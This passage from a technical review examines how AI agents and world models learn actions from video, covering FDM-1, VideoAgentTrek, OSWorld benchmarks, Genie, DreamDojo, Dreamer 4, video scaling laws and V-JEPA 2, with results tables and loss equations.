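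The rest of the evidence comes from the company's demonstration videos, in which FDM-1 shapes a gear in the design program Blender, finds a bug in a mock banking app, and drives around a block in San Francisco. Each video shows that the model can do the task at least once. The gear video used a system that copies a computer's exact state so that many attempts can start from the same point. This is a sensible way to use a model that sometimes fails, but one can infer little from the finished gear about how often an attempt succeeds.

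Standard Intelligence released FDM-1 without a score on any public benchmark. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announces $75 million of new investment, the six-person company calls FDM-1 "early results" and says it expects its series of models to reach superhuman performance on general computer tasks. The update doesn't name a successor to FDM-1.

### Actions that leave no trace

Another team has published a test of the method. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labelled 39,000 YouTube tutorials, extracting 1.52 million actions, and used them to train a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model completed 4.5% of the 369 Linux desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Training on human demonstrations with logged actions raised this to 9.3%. Training on the labelled videos before the demonstrations raised it to 15.8%, about 24 more tasks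 than with demonstrations alone. With half of the video data, the score was 13.3%, so the second half added less than the first.

The improvement probably doesn't come from video alone. For each action, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, write a short note on what the person was trying to do, based on the screen and the narration. Their model trained on these notes along with the actions, so the notes may account for some of the improvement. It also trained on some examples that match descriptions to places on the screen.

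They report more detailed checks on their labels than are available for FDM-1. One model finds each action in the video, and a second identifies details such as where a click landed or what the person typed. They tested the first model on 23 hours of logged recordings and had people judge 500 of the second model's outputs on web tutorials.

| Action | Share found | Details judged correct |
|---|---|---|
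| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Press a key | 8% | 36% |

The last row covers key presses other than typing text. Overall, the first model found 70% of actions and the second got 66% of the details right, so the pipeline recovers somewhat under half of what people did.

The score on OSWorld-Verified rose anyway, and Baker and colleagues found that fairly rough labels were good enough. Random errors tend to average out over a large dataset. If the inferred click is slightly too far left in some videos and slightly too far right in others, a policy can still learn where the button is. Missing key presses don't average out, because the error is always in the same direction. Suppose people type a search and press Enter, but the labels record only the typing. A policy trained on those labels would learn to type the search and wait for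 the results, which every later step of the task depends on. More video with the same gap would reinforce the mistake.

Longer stretches of video help identify a copy action, which becomes evident later when the user pastes, but they can't help when the evidence never appears, as with a keyboard shortcut that does the same thing as a menu click.

Employers can log workers' actions directly instead of inferring them from video. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*, based on a Reuters report, describes a programme at Meta that records clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on its American staff's computers. An employer with 20,000 office workers on 40-hour weeks could log 11 million hours in about 14 weeks. Workers may well object, and TechRadar notes that European rules limit such monitoring much more strictly than American ones. But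 if large companies go ahead, inferring actions from web video would become less necessary for office software, though it would remain useful for work that no single employer can record.

### Comparison with screenshot agents

Computer-use agents are usually built by training a vision-language model to act on still screenshots. Standard Intelligence argued when it launched FDM-1 that agents built this way can't do long tasks and won't scale to competence, but the agents' scores since then don't support that.

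Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), updated in August, compared with 15.8% for Lu and colleagues. It used the ordinary interface, without writing code to get around it. The comparison isn't a fair test of video training, because Lu and colleagues used a small model from 2025 and the developers of the leading agents may also have trained on screen recordings. But it shows that agents can get very good at short desktop tasks while looking at one screenshot at a time.

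*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim that involves following a tutorial, matching receipts to bank charges, and responding to an email that arrives midway. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 for the original OSWorld. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks.

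The benchmark has two scores. Epoch AI explains that one is the share of tasks where every checkpoint passes, and the other, the partial score, is the average share of checkpoints passed. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. Steel.dev, which tracks results, lists scores of 27.3% and 62.7% for a later run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark. Anthropic reports a partial score of 66.1% for Claude Fable 5. As of 3 September, when Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was last updated, the official leaderboard had not changed since June, so most newer figures come from developers or outside trackers.

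*OSWorld 2.0* tests little of what a video model is good at. Only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing while the agent decides what to do, and the test setup pauses for three seconds after every action. Agents can also do much of the work without the mouse. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to other software. A model like FDM-1 could open a terminal and type commands, but it would have to know how to program, which language models already do much better. FDM-1's advantage is in continuous work such as 3D modelling, where a person adjusts a movement while making it.

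Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* fail mostly because they forget a stated requirement, miss a message that arrives midway, guess when they should ask the user, or submit without checking, rather than because they mishandle the interface. They spend less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their mistakes. Long recordings of real work might help, since they show people going back to fix things, and FDM-1 can process a video about as long as the median task. Polished tutorials are less promising, because their makers tend to edit the mistakes out. Recordings also don't show checking clearly, because a person who rereads a form before sending it appears to do nothing for ten seconds, much like the idle frames that Baker and colleagues deleted.

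## World models that infer controls from video

Baker and colleagues needed people to log their key presses before a model could label anyone else's video, as did Standard Intelligence. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a model that learned a set of controls from videos of games, with no record of what the players pressed.

### Eight unlabelled buttons

Genie learns latent actions, which are compact codes for whatever changed between two frames. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the one that comes next, and picks one of eight codes. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the code, and has to rebuild the next frame from them. In simplified form, the two networks together

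minimise ‖oₜ₊₁ − D(o₁, …, oₜ, zₜ)‖, where zₜ = E(o₁, …, oₜ₊₁)

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder and zₜ is the code.

The encoder sees the next frame, so with a large enough code the two networks could just copy it. Eight codes are too few for that, because choosing one of eight takes three bits, while an uncompressed frame at Genie's training resolution of 160 by 90 pixels takes about 350,000. The three bits reduce the loss most when they describe something that changes much of the picture and that the earlier frames don't reveal. In a platform game, where a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side, the earlier frames show where the ground is and that a falling character will keep falling, but not whether the player is about to jump. The codes therefore end up standing for things like jumping and moving right.

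To play, a person supplies a starting picture and picks a code for each new frame. The codes are unlabeled, so the player has to learn what they do by trying them, as with an unfamiliar game controller. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one picture to another. The small decoder is used only during training, and a separate network with 10.1 billion parameters generates the frames that players see. The team trained the system on 30,000 hours of platform-game video, filtered from more than 200,000 hours.

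The team tested the codes on CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in the training videos. The encoder labelled videos of expert play with codes, and a policy learned to predict the expert's next code. The team then used a small set of moves labelled with the real actions to match each code to an action. With 200 such moves, the policy solved as many levels as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions. The matching ignored what was on the screen, so each code must have meant roughly the same action everywhere in the game. However, this was a favourable test, because eight codes should work best in platform games.

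### Genie 3 and Genie 4

The first Genie ran at about one frame a second and remembered only 16 frames. Genie 3, released in August 2025, generates scenes from a text description at 24 frames a second, according to The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025). DeepMind has tested its game-playing agent, SIMA, in these scenes.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it adds sound and dialogue and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But when DeepMind launched Genie 3, it said the model stayed consistent for a few minutes. The comparison may be of how far back each model remembers, since The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* says Genie 3 took up to a minute of earlier detail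 into account.

The controls have improved less than the pictures. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) notes that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), people control Genie 4 with a keyboard and typed instructions, while a Gemini model monitors the scene and checks whether each step of an event has happened. Some of the sensible cause and effect in Genie 4 may therefore come from Gemini. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which another Gemini model split robot tasks into steps for Genie 4 to simulate. The article also says that details still drift over longer runs.

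These accounts don't establish whether Genie 3 and 4 still get their controls from latent actions. They show how good simulated scenes have become, but papers from other groups are better evidence of what latent actions can do.

### Codes for the wrong thing

Most of the unpredictable changes in a platform game come from one player, but in ordinary video they can come from anywhere. If someone films a jar being opened and the camera shakes, the shake moves every pixel while the turning lid moves only a few, so a small code would reduce the loss most by encoding the shake. If another person walks past, the code may encode their movement.

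Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, studied this problem at Meta, using the YouTube collection that Hwang and colleagues also used. Their model predicts features from V-JEPA 2 instead of pixels. They compared a short list of codes, as in Genie, with codes made of 128 continuous numbers. Continuous numbers can hold a lot of information, so the team had to restrict them. One method adds random noise to the code, which wipes out fine distinctions. The model then learns to

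minimise prediction error + β · KL(q(zₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁), N(0, 1))

where q is the range of codes the encoder might produce for a pair of frames, N(0, 1) is standard random noise and KL measures how far apart they are. If β is very large, the code becomes pure noise and says nothing about the video. If β is very small, the code may carry far more than the action. The team also tried penalising codes that use many numbers at once. *CLAW* (2026) uses another constraint, fixing the length of the code so that only its direction can vary.

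Using a short list of codes worked little better than using no code at all. When a man walked into a room, the model could reproduce him from continuous codes, but it produced a blob from the short list. The continuous codes didn't record the exact colour of his shirt, which suggests that they describe the event more than the pixels.

Garrido and colleagues spliced unrelated videos together to test whether the codes simply contained the next frame. If they did, the model could easily predict the frame after the cut, but prediction error at least doubled with every type of code. The researchers also inferred codes from one video, applied them to a second, inferred codes again from the result and applied those to the first video. The error rose by at most about a third, so the codes kept much of the movement through both transfers.

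The learned codes were tied to the camera's view. When the team applied the code for a man walking to a video of two people, only the person closest to the walker's position in the picture began to move. The code seems to mean something like "whatever is here moves left". Position in the frame is one of the few things that YouTube videos of hands, dogs, cars and crowds all share. This can be useful, since the same kind of code also stopped a ball in flight and sent it left. But a robot command such as "move the gripper forward" corresponds to a different code for every camera position.

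Garrido and colleagues therefore trained a small controller to convert robot commands into codes. When it received only the commands, it learned to output a code for no movement. When it also received the earlier frames, it could be used to plan simple arm movements about as accurately as a version of V-JEPA 2 trained with real robot actions, though less accurately than the best existing model for the task.

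More video improved the model's predictions on YouTube clips but produced no clear trend in robot planning. Longer training helped with both. The team suggests that planning tests with simple movements can't show the value of richer codes. That may be right, but then the experiment gives little evidence that control will keep improving as video accumulates.

### DreamDojo

First-person video avoids some of these difficulties, because the camera wearer's hands usually cause the main event. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person video. Nearly all the footage came from people NVIDIA recruited to record tasks in homes, shops, factories and offices. The dataset has no motor commands, but it was purpose-made and is quite unlike a random sample of YouTube videos.

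Each DreamDojo code consists of 32 continuous numbers, which the encoder infers from two neighbouring frames. Gao and colleagues trained an existing video generator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, to predict human video given the codes. They then replaced the layer that reads the codes and trained the whole model further on a robot's real commands.

The paper compared four kinds of pretraining to find out what the codes contributed. Each model then trained on the same robot data and predicted videos of a humanoid robot handling objects and making movements absent from that data. The scores are in decibels, and a higher score means the predicted pixels are closer to the real ones. An increase of three decibels means the squared error is half as large.

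| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory test | Household-object test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video alone | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with measured hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions gave 88% of the benefit of measured movements in one test and 75% in the other. Video alone gave a bit over half the benefit in the first test and none in the second. Similarly, *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining robot policies without action labels matched or slightly beat pretraining with them. The improvements in the table are modest, though. The larger gain from latent actions, 0.39 decibels, cuts the squared error by about 9%.

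Most of the benefit also came from very little video. Gao and colleagues pretrained one model on the 55 hours from their own laboratory, another on those plus 829 hours of household tasks, and a third on all 44,711 hours. Across four tests, the 55 hours gave between 68% and 77% of the total gain in decibels. These shares somewhat understate the value of the large dataset, because every model trained for the same number of steps and the large dataset supplied only a third of the last model's examples. The encoder that produced the codes had probably also trained on all the footage for all three models.

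Twelve volunteers compared predicted videos of scenes that an image editor had given new backgrounds. They preferred DreamDojo's physics to Cosmos-Predict2.5's in 62.5% of comparisons for the two-billion-parameter version and 73.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version. On unusual movements, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing, the smaller version improved by 0.4 decibels on one measure of image quality but did slightly worse on two others.

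DreamDojo is already useful for comparing robot policies. On a fruit-packing task, success rates inside the model correlated with those of the real robot at 0.995. But the model's rates were often too high, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its trouble generating subtle failures. A developer could use the model to pick the best policy but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how often that policy will fail. According to the conference version of *DreamDojo*, a compressed model runs at 10.93 frames a second, which is fast enough for a person to steer a simulated robot live.

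### Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested how few real key presses a world model needs. They trained their model, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that contractors had recorded for Baker and colleagues, but replaced most of the actions with a placeholder. They used two measures of how well the model predicted the effects of key presses, one comparing pixels and the other comparing local structure, such as edges. On both, 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

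| Actions the model received | Pixels | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| First 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from the ordinary game world, tested in two others | 76% | 80% |

The last row covers the Nether and the End, two extra Minecraft worlds with their own blocks and scenery. The model was trained on video from both worlds but received no actions from either, and it still predicted most of the effect of the controls there. It combined what it had learned about the keys in one world with what it had learned about how the other two look. This is an easier test than web video would be, because all the footage came from the same recording project.

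The team also trained an agent inside Dreamer 4, without having it play the real game during training. The model starts from a recorded scene, the agent chooses key presses, and the model generates what follows. Another part of the network, trained on the game's event logs, predicts whether the agent has completed its task, and training adjusts the agent to succeed more often. As in Baker and colleagues' Minecraft training, a penalty keeps the agent's behavior close to what it learned from human play.

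In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the real game works much better. The program that Baker and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games. Every Minecraft agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes an earlier Dreamer, discovered diamonds through practice without human data. Dreamer 4's result still matters for settings such as robotics, where practice is slow or dangerous.

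The diamond result is weaker evidence about unlabelled video. The agent's world model had the actions for all 2,541 hours, so the result doesn't show what an agent could do with actions for only 100 hours. Hafner and colleagues also say that they used 100 times less data than Baker and colleagues, but this counts the 270,000 hours of web video before filtering. The ratio is about 28 using only the 70,000 hours left after filtering.

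### Scaling and the size of a token

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a computing budget between a larger world model and more training data. The Microsoft team had 8.6 years of recorded play, with controller actions, from the team combat game Bleeding Edge. They represented each frame as either 256 or 540 tokens, then fitted power laws for how the best model size and number of training tokens change with compute.

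| Tokens per frame | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Growth with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | Model 10 times larger, 10 times the tokens |
| 540 | C^0.62 | C^0.38 | Model 17 times larger, 6 times the tokens |

At 256 tokens, the split is close to the one for text, and the fit held when Pearce and colleagues trained an 894-million-parameter model on ten times the compute of the original runs. At 540 tokens, more of any extra compute should go to model size. The exact exponent there is uncertain, because a second way of fitting the same runs gave 0.78 instead of 0.62.

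The frames are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the tokenizer divides them. If one token covers a whole jar lid, the model has to work out what the lid will do to predict it. When the lid is split into four tokens, the model can mostly predict the fourth from the first three. Pearce and colleagues point out that tokens that are easier to predict require both a smaller model and fewer examples, but that theory can't be used to predict which requirement should fall more. In their experiments, the number of examples needed fell more, probably because the extra tokens mostly repeat information from their neighbours, so the model learns less from each one. They found the same pattern in robot video and even in text, where the exponent for model size was 0.66 when they split text into single letters and 0.44 when they used longer pieces.

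The best split of compute between model size and data also depends on the prediction task. When models predicted the player's actions from 540-token frames, the best model size grew only as C^0.32, where C is training compute, so most of the extra compute was best spent on data. Only 16 of every 556 tokens in that task are actions, so the model gets feedback on about 3% of its input. Feeding in each frame as a single summary raised the exponent to 0.66.

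Forecasters therefore have no single scaling law for video to use. A forecast that takes its token count from one encoder and its exponent from another could be badly wrong about whether video or computing power will run out first. These curves also describe only the models' loss. Pearce and colleagues found that lower loss correlated with better generated video, at around 0.8, but they didn't test whether agents trained in the better models would play better.

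### Actions nobody took

The main theoretical objection to this approach is that videos of what people did don't determine what would have happened if they had acted differently. If nobody in the videos turns a jar lid the wrong way, a model that predicts that doing so would tighten the lid fits the clips as well as one that predicts it would open the lid.

People also choose their actions for reasons the camera may not show. Suppose cooks tap a lid with a spoon only when it feels stuck. Loose lids open 95% of the time. Stuck lids open 40% of the time without tapping and 60% with it. In the videos, tapped jars open 60% of the time and untapped ones 95%, so tapping appears to make things worse. In fact it helps, but the 40% never appears in the footage, because nobody leaves a stuck lid untapped. In notation, the videos give

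p(opens | tapped) = 0.60 and p(opens | not tapped) = 0.95

while a planner facing a stuck jar needs

p(opens | stuck, do(tap)) = 0.60 and p(opens | stuck, do(not tap)) = 0.40

where "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of the circumstances.

Existing models make this kind of mistake. Hafner and colleagues had people build small structures inside several Minecraft world models. In Oasis, placing a few blocks made large structures appear that the player hadn't built. People who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, so the model filled in the rest. Dreamer 4 avoided this, and players completed 14 of 16 tasks in it, compared with 5 in Oasis. The part of Dreamer 4 that predicts frames also isn't given the agent's task. Otherwise it could learn that people looking for diamonds tend to find them, and generate diamonds whatever the agent does.

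Latent actions add another difficulty because the encoder infers them from the outcome. The code records what changed, and a failed attempt may change nothing visible. For example, a game character who pushes against a wall looks much like one who stands still. This could be one reason why DreamDojo's predictions about robots are too optimistic, although Gao and colleagues don't make this connection.

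The objection is weaker when the footage is varied. People open doors by pushing and by pulling, and often get it wrong, so a large collection of videos contains many accidental experiments. Gao and colleagues argue that robot datasets lack this variety because they consist mostly of expert demonstrations, which is one of their reasons for using human video. Minecraft is especially suitable because players try almost everything, the screen shows most of what matters, and each key does the same thing for every player.

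A small amount of action data can connect what a model has learned from video to a particular set of controls. Two hundred moves were enough for Genie's codes in CoinRun, and 100 hours were enough for most of Minecraft. But if the recordings show only the usual behaviour, labelling the actions won't supply the missing outcomes. In the stuck-jar example, a perfect record of every tap wouldn't change the misleading percentages. The data has to include actions that don't depend on the hidden circumstances, such as a robot's own clumsy attempts, which Gao and colleagues suggest adding to future training. For the jars, a few hours of footage would be enough if a coin toss decided which lids the cook tapped.

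## V-JEPA 2: predicting features instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues introduced in June 2025, predicts only features of the missing video, whereas Genie, DreamDojo and Dreamer 4 generate the frames they predict. V-JEPA 2 builds on V-JEPA, which was trained only to predict features. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced that earlier model.

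### Hiding part of a clip

Training divides each clip into two-frame blocks and hides some of them, covering the same areas of the picture for the whole clip. If a jar lid were hidden in only one frame, the model could copy it from the next. Because the lid is hidden throughout, the model has to infer it from the hand, the arm and the rest of the jar.

The loss given earlier for V-JEPA 2 was simplified. In full, it is

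minimise ‖P(E(x), m) − sg(E′(y))‖₁

As before, x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the complete clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder and P is the much smaller predictor. E′ is the slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the targets. The term sg ("stop-gradient") means that training adjusts E and P to match the targets but never adjusts the targets to match the predictions.

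After each training step the copy moves slightly towards the encoder:

θ′ ← 0.99925 · θ′ + 0.00075 · θ

where θ stands for the encoder's parameters and θ′ for the copy's. At this rate the copy needs about 900 steps to close half of any gap. Together with the stop-gradient, this makes it unlikely that the encoder will settle on identical features for everything, though it doesn't rule that out.

The features aren't much smaller than the video. The largest model turns each block of 1,536 colour values into 1,408 numbers, but those numbers don't have to record details such as the glint on the glass.

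### Recognising and anticipating actions

To test the features, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network on labelled examples to name actions. V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a later edition of Goyal and colleagues' dataset, while the best of three image encoders scored 55.4%. Image encoders are at a disadvantage on this task because they process each frame separately, and telling "opening" from "closing" requires comparing frames. The newer version of SigLIP did better than V-JEPA 2 at naming objects in photographs, by 88.0% to 85.1%.

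Training on clips from Something-Something, even without their labels, may have raised V-JEPA 2's score. But a version trained only on unselected YouTube video scored 73.6%, so those clips explain little of the lead.

Another test, Epic-Kitchens-100, uses 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. Each clip stops one second before an action begins, and the model predicts the five most likely next actions from 3,568 possibilities. V-JEPA 2 included the right one 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best model. Some of its mistakes were close, such as predicting that the cook would put down a package of spices when the package was tea. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. The test only measures how well a model predicts what cooks usually do.

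The features also help a language model answer questions about video. The team connected several frozen encoders to the same language model and trained each combination on 18 million image-text and video-text pairs. With V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had been trained without captions, the language model averaged 52.3% across seven tests, compared with 49.1% for the best image encoder, which had been trained with them.

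### More video and better-chosen video

Assran and colleagues measured how much each change to the original V-JEPA recipe improved the average score on six classification tests. They made the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

| Change | Gain in points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | – | 84.2% |
| From 2 million to 22 million videos and images | 1.0 | 85.2% |
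| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 | 86.7% |
| From 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| Larger frames, and clips of 16 seconds instead of 4 | 0.7 | 88.2% |

The two models in the data comparison trained for the same number of steps, so the one-point gain came from more varied data rather than more training. Using eleven times as many videos and images helped less than making the model about three times as large.

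The figure "over one million hours" also describes the collection better than the training. The published schedule and batch size imply that V-JEPA 2 processed about 740,000 hours of video, counting repeats. The collection included 1.6 million hours of general YouTube video, but the team drew only 18.8% of training examples from it, or about 185,000 hours. They gave the same weight to Kinetics, a 614-hour set of short action clips, so training went through Kinetics about 300 times.

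The team also compared selected and unselected YouTube video using a larger model and mixtures with other data. To select the video, they split it into 316 million scenes, grouped similar scenes, and kept the 115 million scenes in groups that matched the four benchmarks. The table shows average scores on four classification tests from their shorter training runs.

| Training data | 300 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
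|---|---|---|
| Unselected YouTube only | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| Selected YouTube only | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| Mixture with unselected YouTube | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Mixture with selected YouTube | 81.4% | 83.7% |

Selecting YouTube videos helped when YouTube was the only source, but made little difference once the training data included smaller, hand-built datasets. A larger model trained on unselected video also did slightly better than a smaller one trained on selected video. The datasets for three of the four tests had guided the selection. On the fourth, ImageNet, selecting the YouTube videos changed the score by no more than 0.2 points, so the benefit may be smaller for developers who don't know in advance what their model will need to do.

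Longer training gave a stronger reason to select the video. The billion-parameter models trained on the two mixtures improved at about the same rate for roughly 180,000 steps, but then the one trained on unselected video began to get worse. If that happens generally, unselected video would be enough for a short training run but not for a long one. However, this was a single comparison, and it used the same tests, which favoured the selected data.

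### Planning with a robot arm

For the robot stage, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. Given an action, the new model predicts the features of the next frame.

To use it, someone gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for the action that

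minimises ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where a is the action, s is the gripper's position, z is the features of the current camera image and z_goal is the features of the photograph. The planner tries 800 random actions, keeps the ten whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples new actions around those. After ten rounds the robot makes one movement of up to about 13 centimetres, takes a new camera image, and plans again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

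The team tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the robot data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate over a million robot recordings. The table averages results from the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot training | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
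| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing it requires grasping it first. The success rates must therefore depend a lot on how the team set up each task. For picking and placing, the planner received two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. For a job like opening a jar, someone would first have to photograph the intermediate stages.

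The model was also sensitive to camera position. It has to infer which way is "forward" from the image, often without the robot's base in view, and its estimate rotated as the camera moved. The team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans. In one predicted sequence, the cup was slightly too low by the final frame.

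The model did learn some effects of its actions. Given the same arm movement with the gripper open, it predicted that the cup would stay where it was. The robot data included both failed and successful attempts, which may have helped.

These results don't show how much the million hours of internet video contributed, because Octo and V-JEPA 2 differ in robot data and control method as well as pretraining. Measuring the video's contribution would require training the same planner with an encoder that wasn't pretrained on video.

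### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them events that can't happen. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, infants who expected to see it tend to look longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this test to the original V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The model predicts the features of upcoming frames, and the researchers used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. Each test has two videos that differ only in whether the event is possible, and the model is right if its error is larger for the impossible one.

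V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. The researchers tested the language models somewhat differently, by asking them in words which video was impossible.

V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. A version trained on tutorial videos scored 86% on the IntPhys test of whether hidden objects continue to exist, compared with 51% for untrained networks. It showed no significant gain on solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that these interactions may be rare in the training videos, that the model's three- or four-second memory may be too short, or that a system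 may need to handle objects itself to learn about them.

More video made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of tutorials, it still scored over 70% on every property in that comparison. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so the model went through those hours about 2,000 times. The kind of video mattered more. When trained only on Something-Something clips, which Goyal and colleagues designed to teach visual common sense, the model performed close to chance.

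The researchers conclude that a system doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics. Their results support this more strongly for object permanence and shape than for contact between objects. A harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on how far even the successful results extend. It uses more realistic computer-generated scenes in which objects stay out of sight for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls straight down a path, which is possible if the path is clear but impossible if a brick is in the way. Because the same movement is possible in one video and impossible in another, a model can't pass by learning that certain movements look odd.

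| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models scored close to chance, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best main-set result from multiple settings. V-JEPA 2 also did worse than the original V-JEPA on the older benchmark, despite a training collection with about ten times as many hours of video. Some of the failure on IntPhys 2 may come from poor memory rather than a poor understanding of physics, because the videos last about ten seconds and the models process only short stretches at a time. The scores date from 2025, so they don't show how current systems would do.

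### The case against pixels

LeCun, a senior author on V-JEPA 2, argues that predicting every pixel is wasteful because it includes details that nobody could predict. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to move left or right. A model that must choose one value for each pixel, and is trained to minimize squared error, does best by drawing a faint leaf in both places. Assran and colleagues also argue that planning by generating video takes a lot of computation. In one laboratory, they gave Cosmos, a video-generating model, the same robot data and planning method as V-JEPA 2. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with a cup and 50% with a box. However, to save time, the team tested only 80 actions in each planning round with Cosmos instead of 800, which may explain some of its failures.

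Cosmos scored 85.4% on the older IntPhys test, nearly as high as V-JEPA 2. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because it works with compressed images designed to reproduce the original pixels. The weak results from VideoMAEv2 may therefore reflect that model more than pixel prediction in general. A generator can also avoid blurring the leaf by producing one plausible outcome at a time instead of an average.

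The loss in feature prediction is harder to interpret than a pixel loss, which always measures error against the same frames. In feature prediction, the targets change as the encoder changes, so the loss can fall because the features have become easier to predict. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues training a V-JEPA model on surgical video, warns that a lower loss doesn't imply better features and relies on separate tests instead. Extending a loss curve is therefore a less reliable way to forecast the abilities of feature predictors than those of pixel predictors.

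*InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) criticises both pixel and feature prediction. It argues that the usual pixel-predicting design forces features to stay too close to raw colour values, which conflicts with recording what is happening. It also argues that feature prediction with a moving target can let the encoder and its targets drift towards features that are easy to predict but leave out useful detail.

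The solution has two stages. First, a model learns to reconstruct pixels while matching image features from SigLIP. Then a new model learns to predict the first model's features, while the first model stays frozen. The table shows how a small version scores across these stages. Kinetics mostly tests recognition of scenes and objects, and Something-Something mostly tests recognition of motion.

| Training | Kinetics | Something-Something v2 |
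|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 47.2% | 28.1% |
| SigLIP features only | 70.7% | 32.1% |
| Pixels and SigLIP features | 69.8% | 31.8% |
| The same, with an improved decoder and predictor | 75.8% | 36.9% |
| Second stage, frozen targets | 76.9% | 56.9% |
| Second stage, slowly updated targets | 74.1% | 54.3% |

The 20-point improvement on motion came from predicting features, which supports LeCun's argument. But the targets worked better when frozen than when slowly updated, and they had to contain visual detail. When Wang and colleagues used frozen SigLIP features as the second-stage targets, the motion score was only 45.7%. Pixels seem useful for learning what to put in the features, even if they aren't the best thing to predict afterwards.

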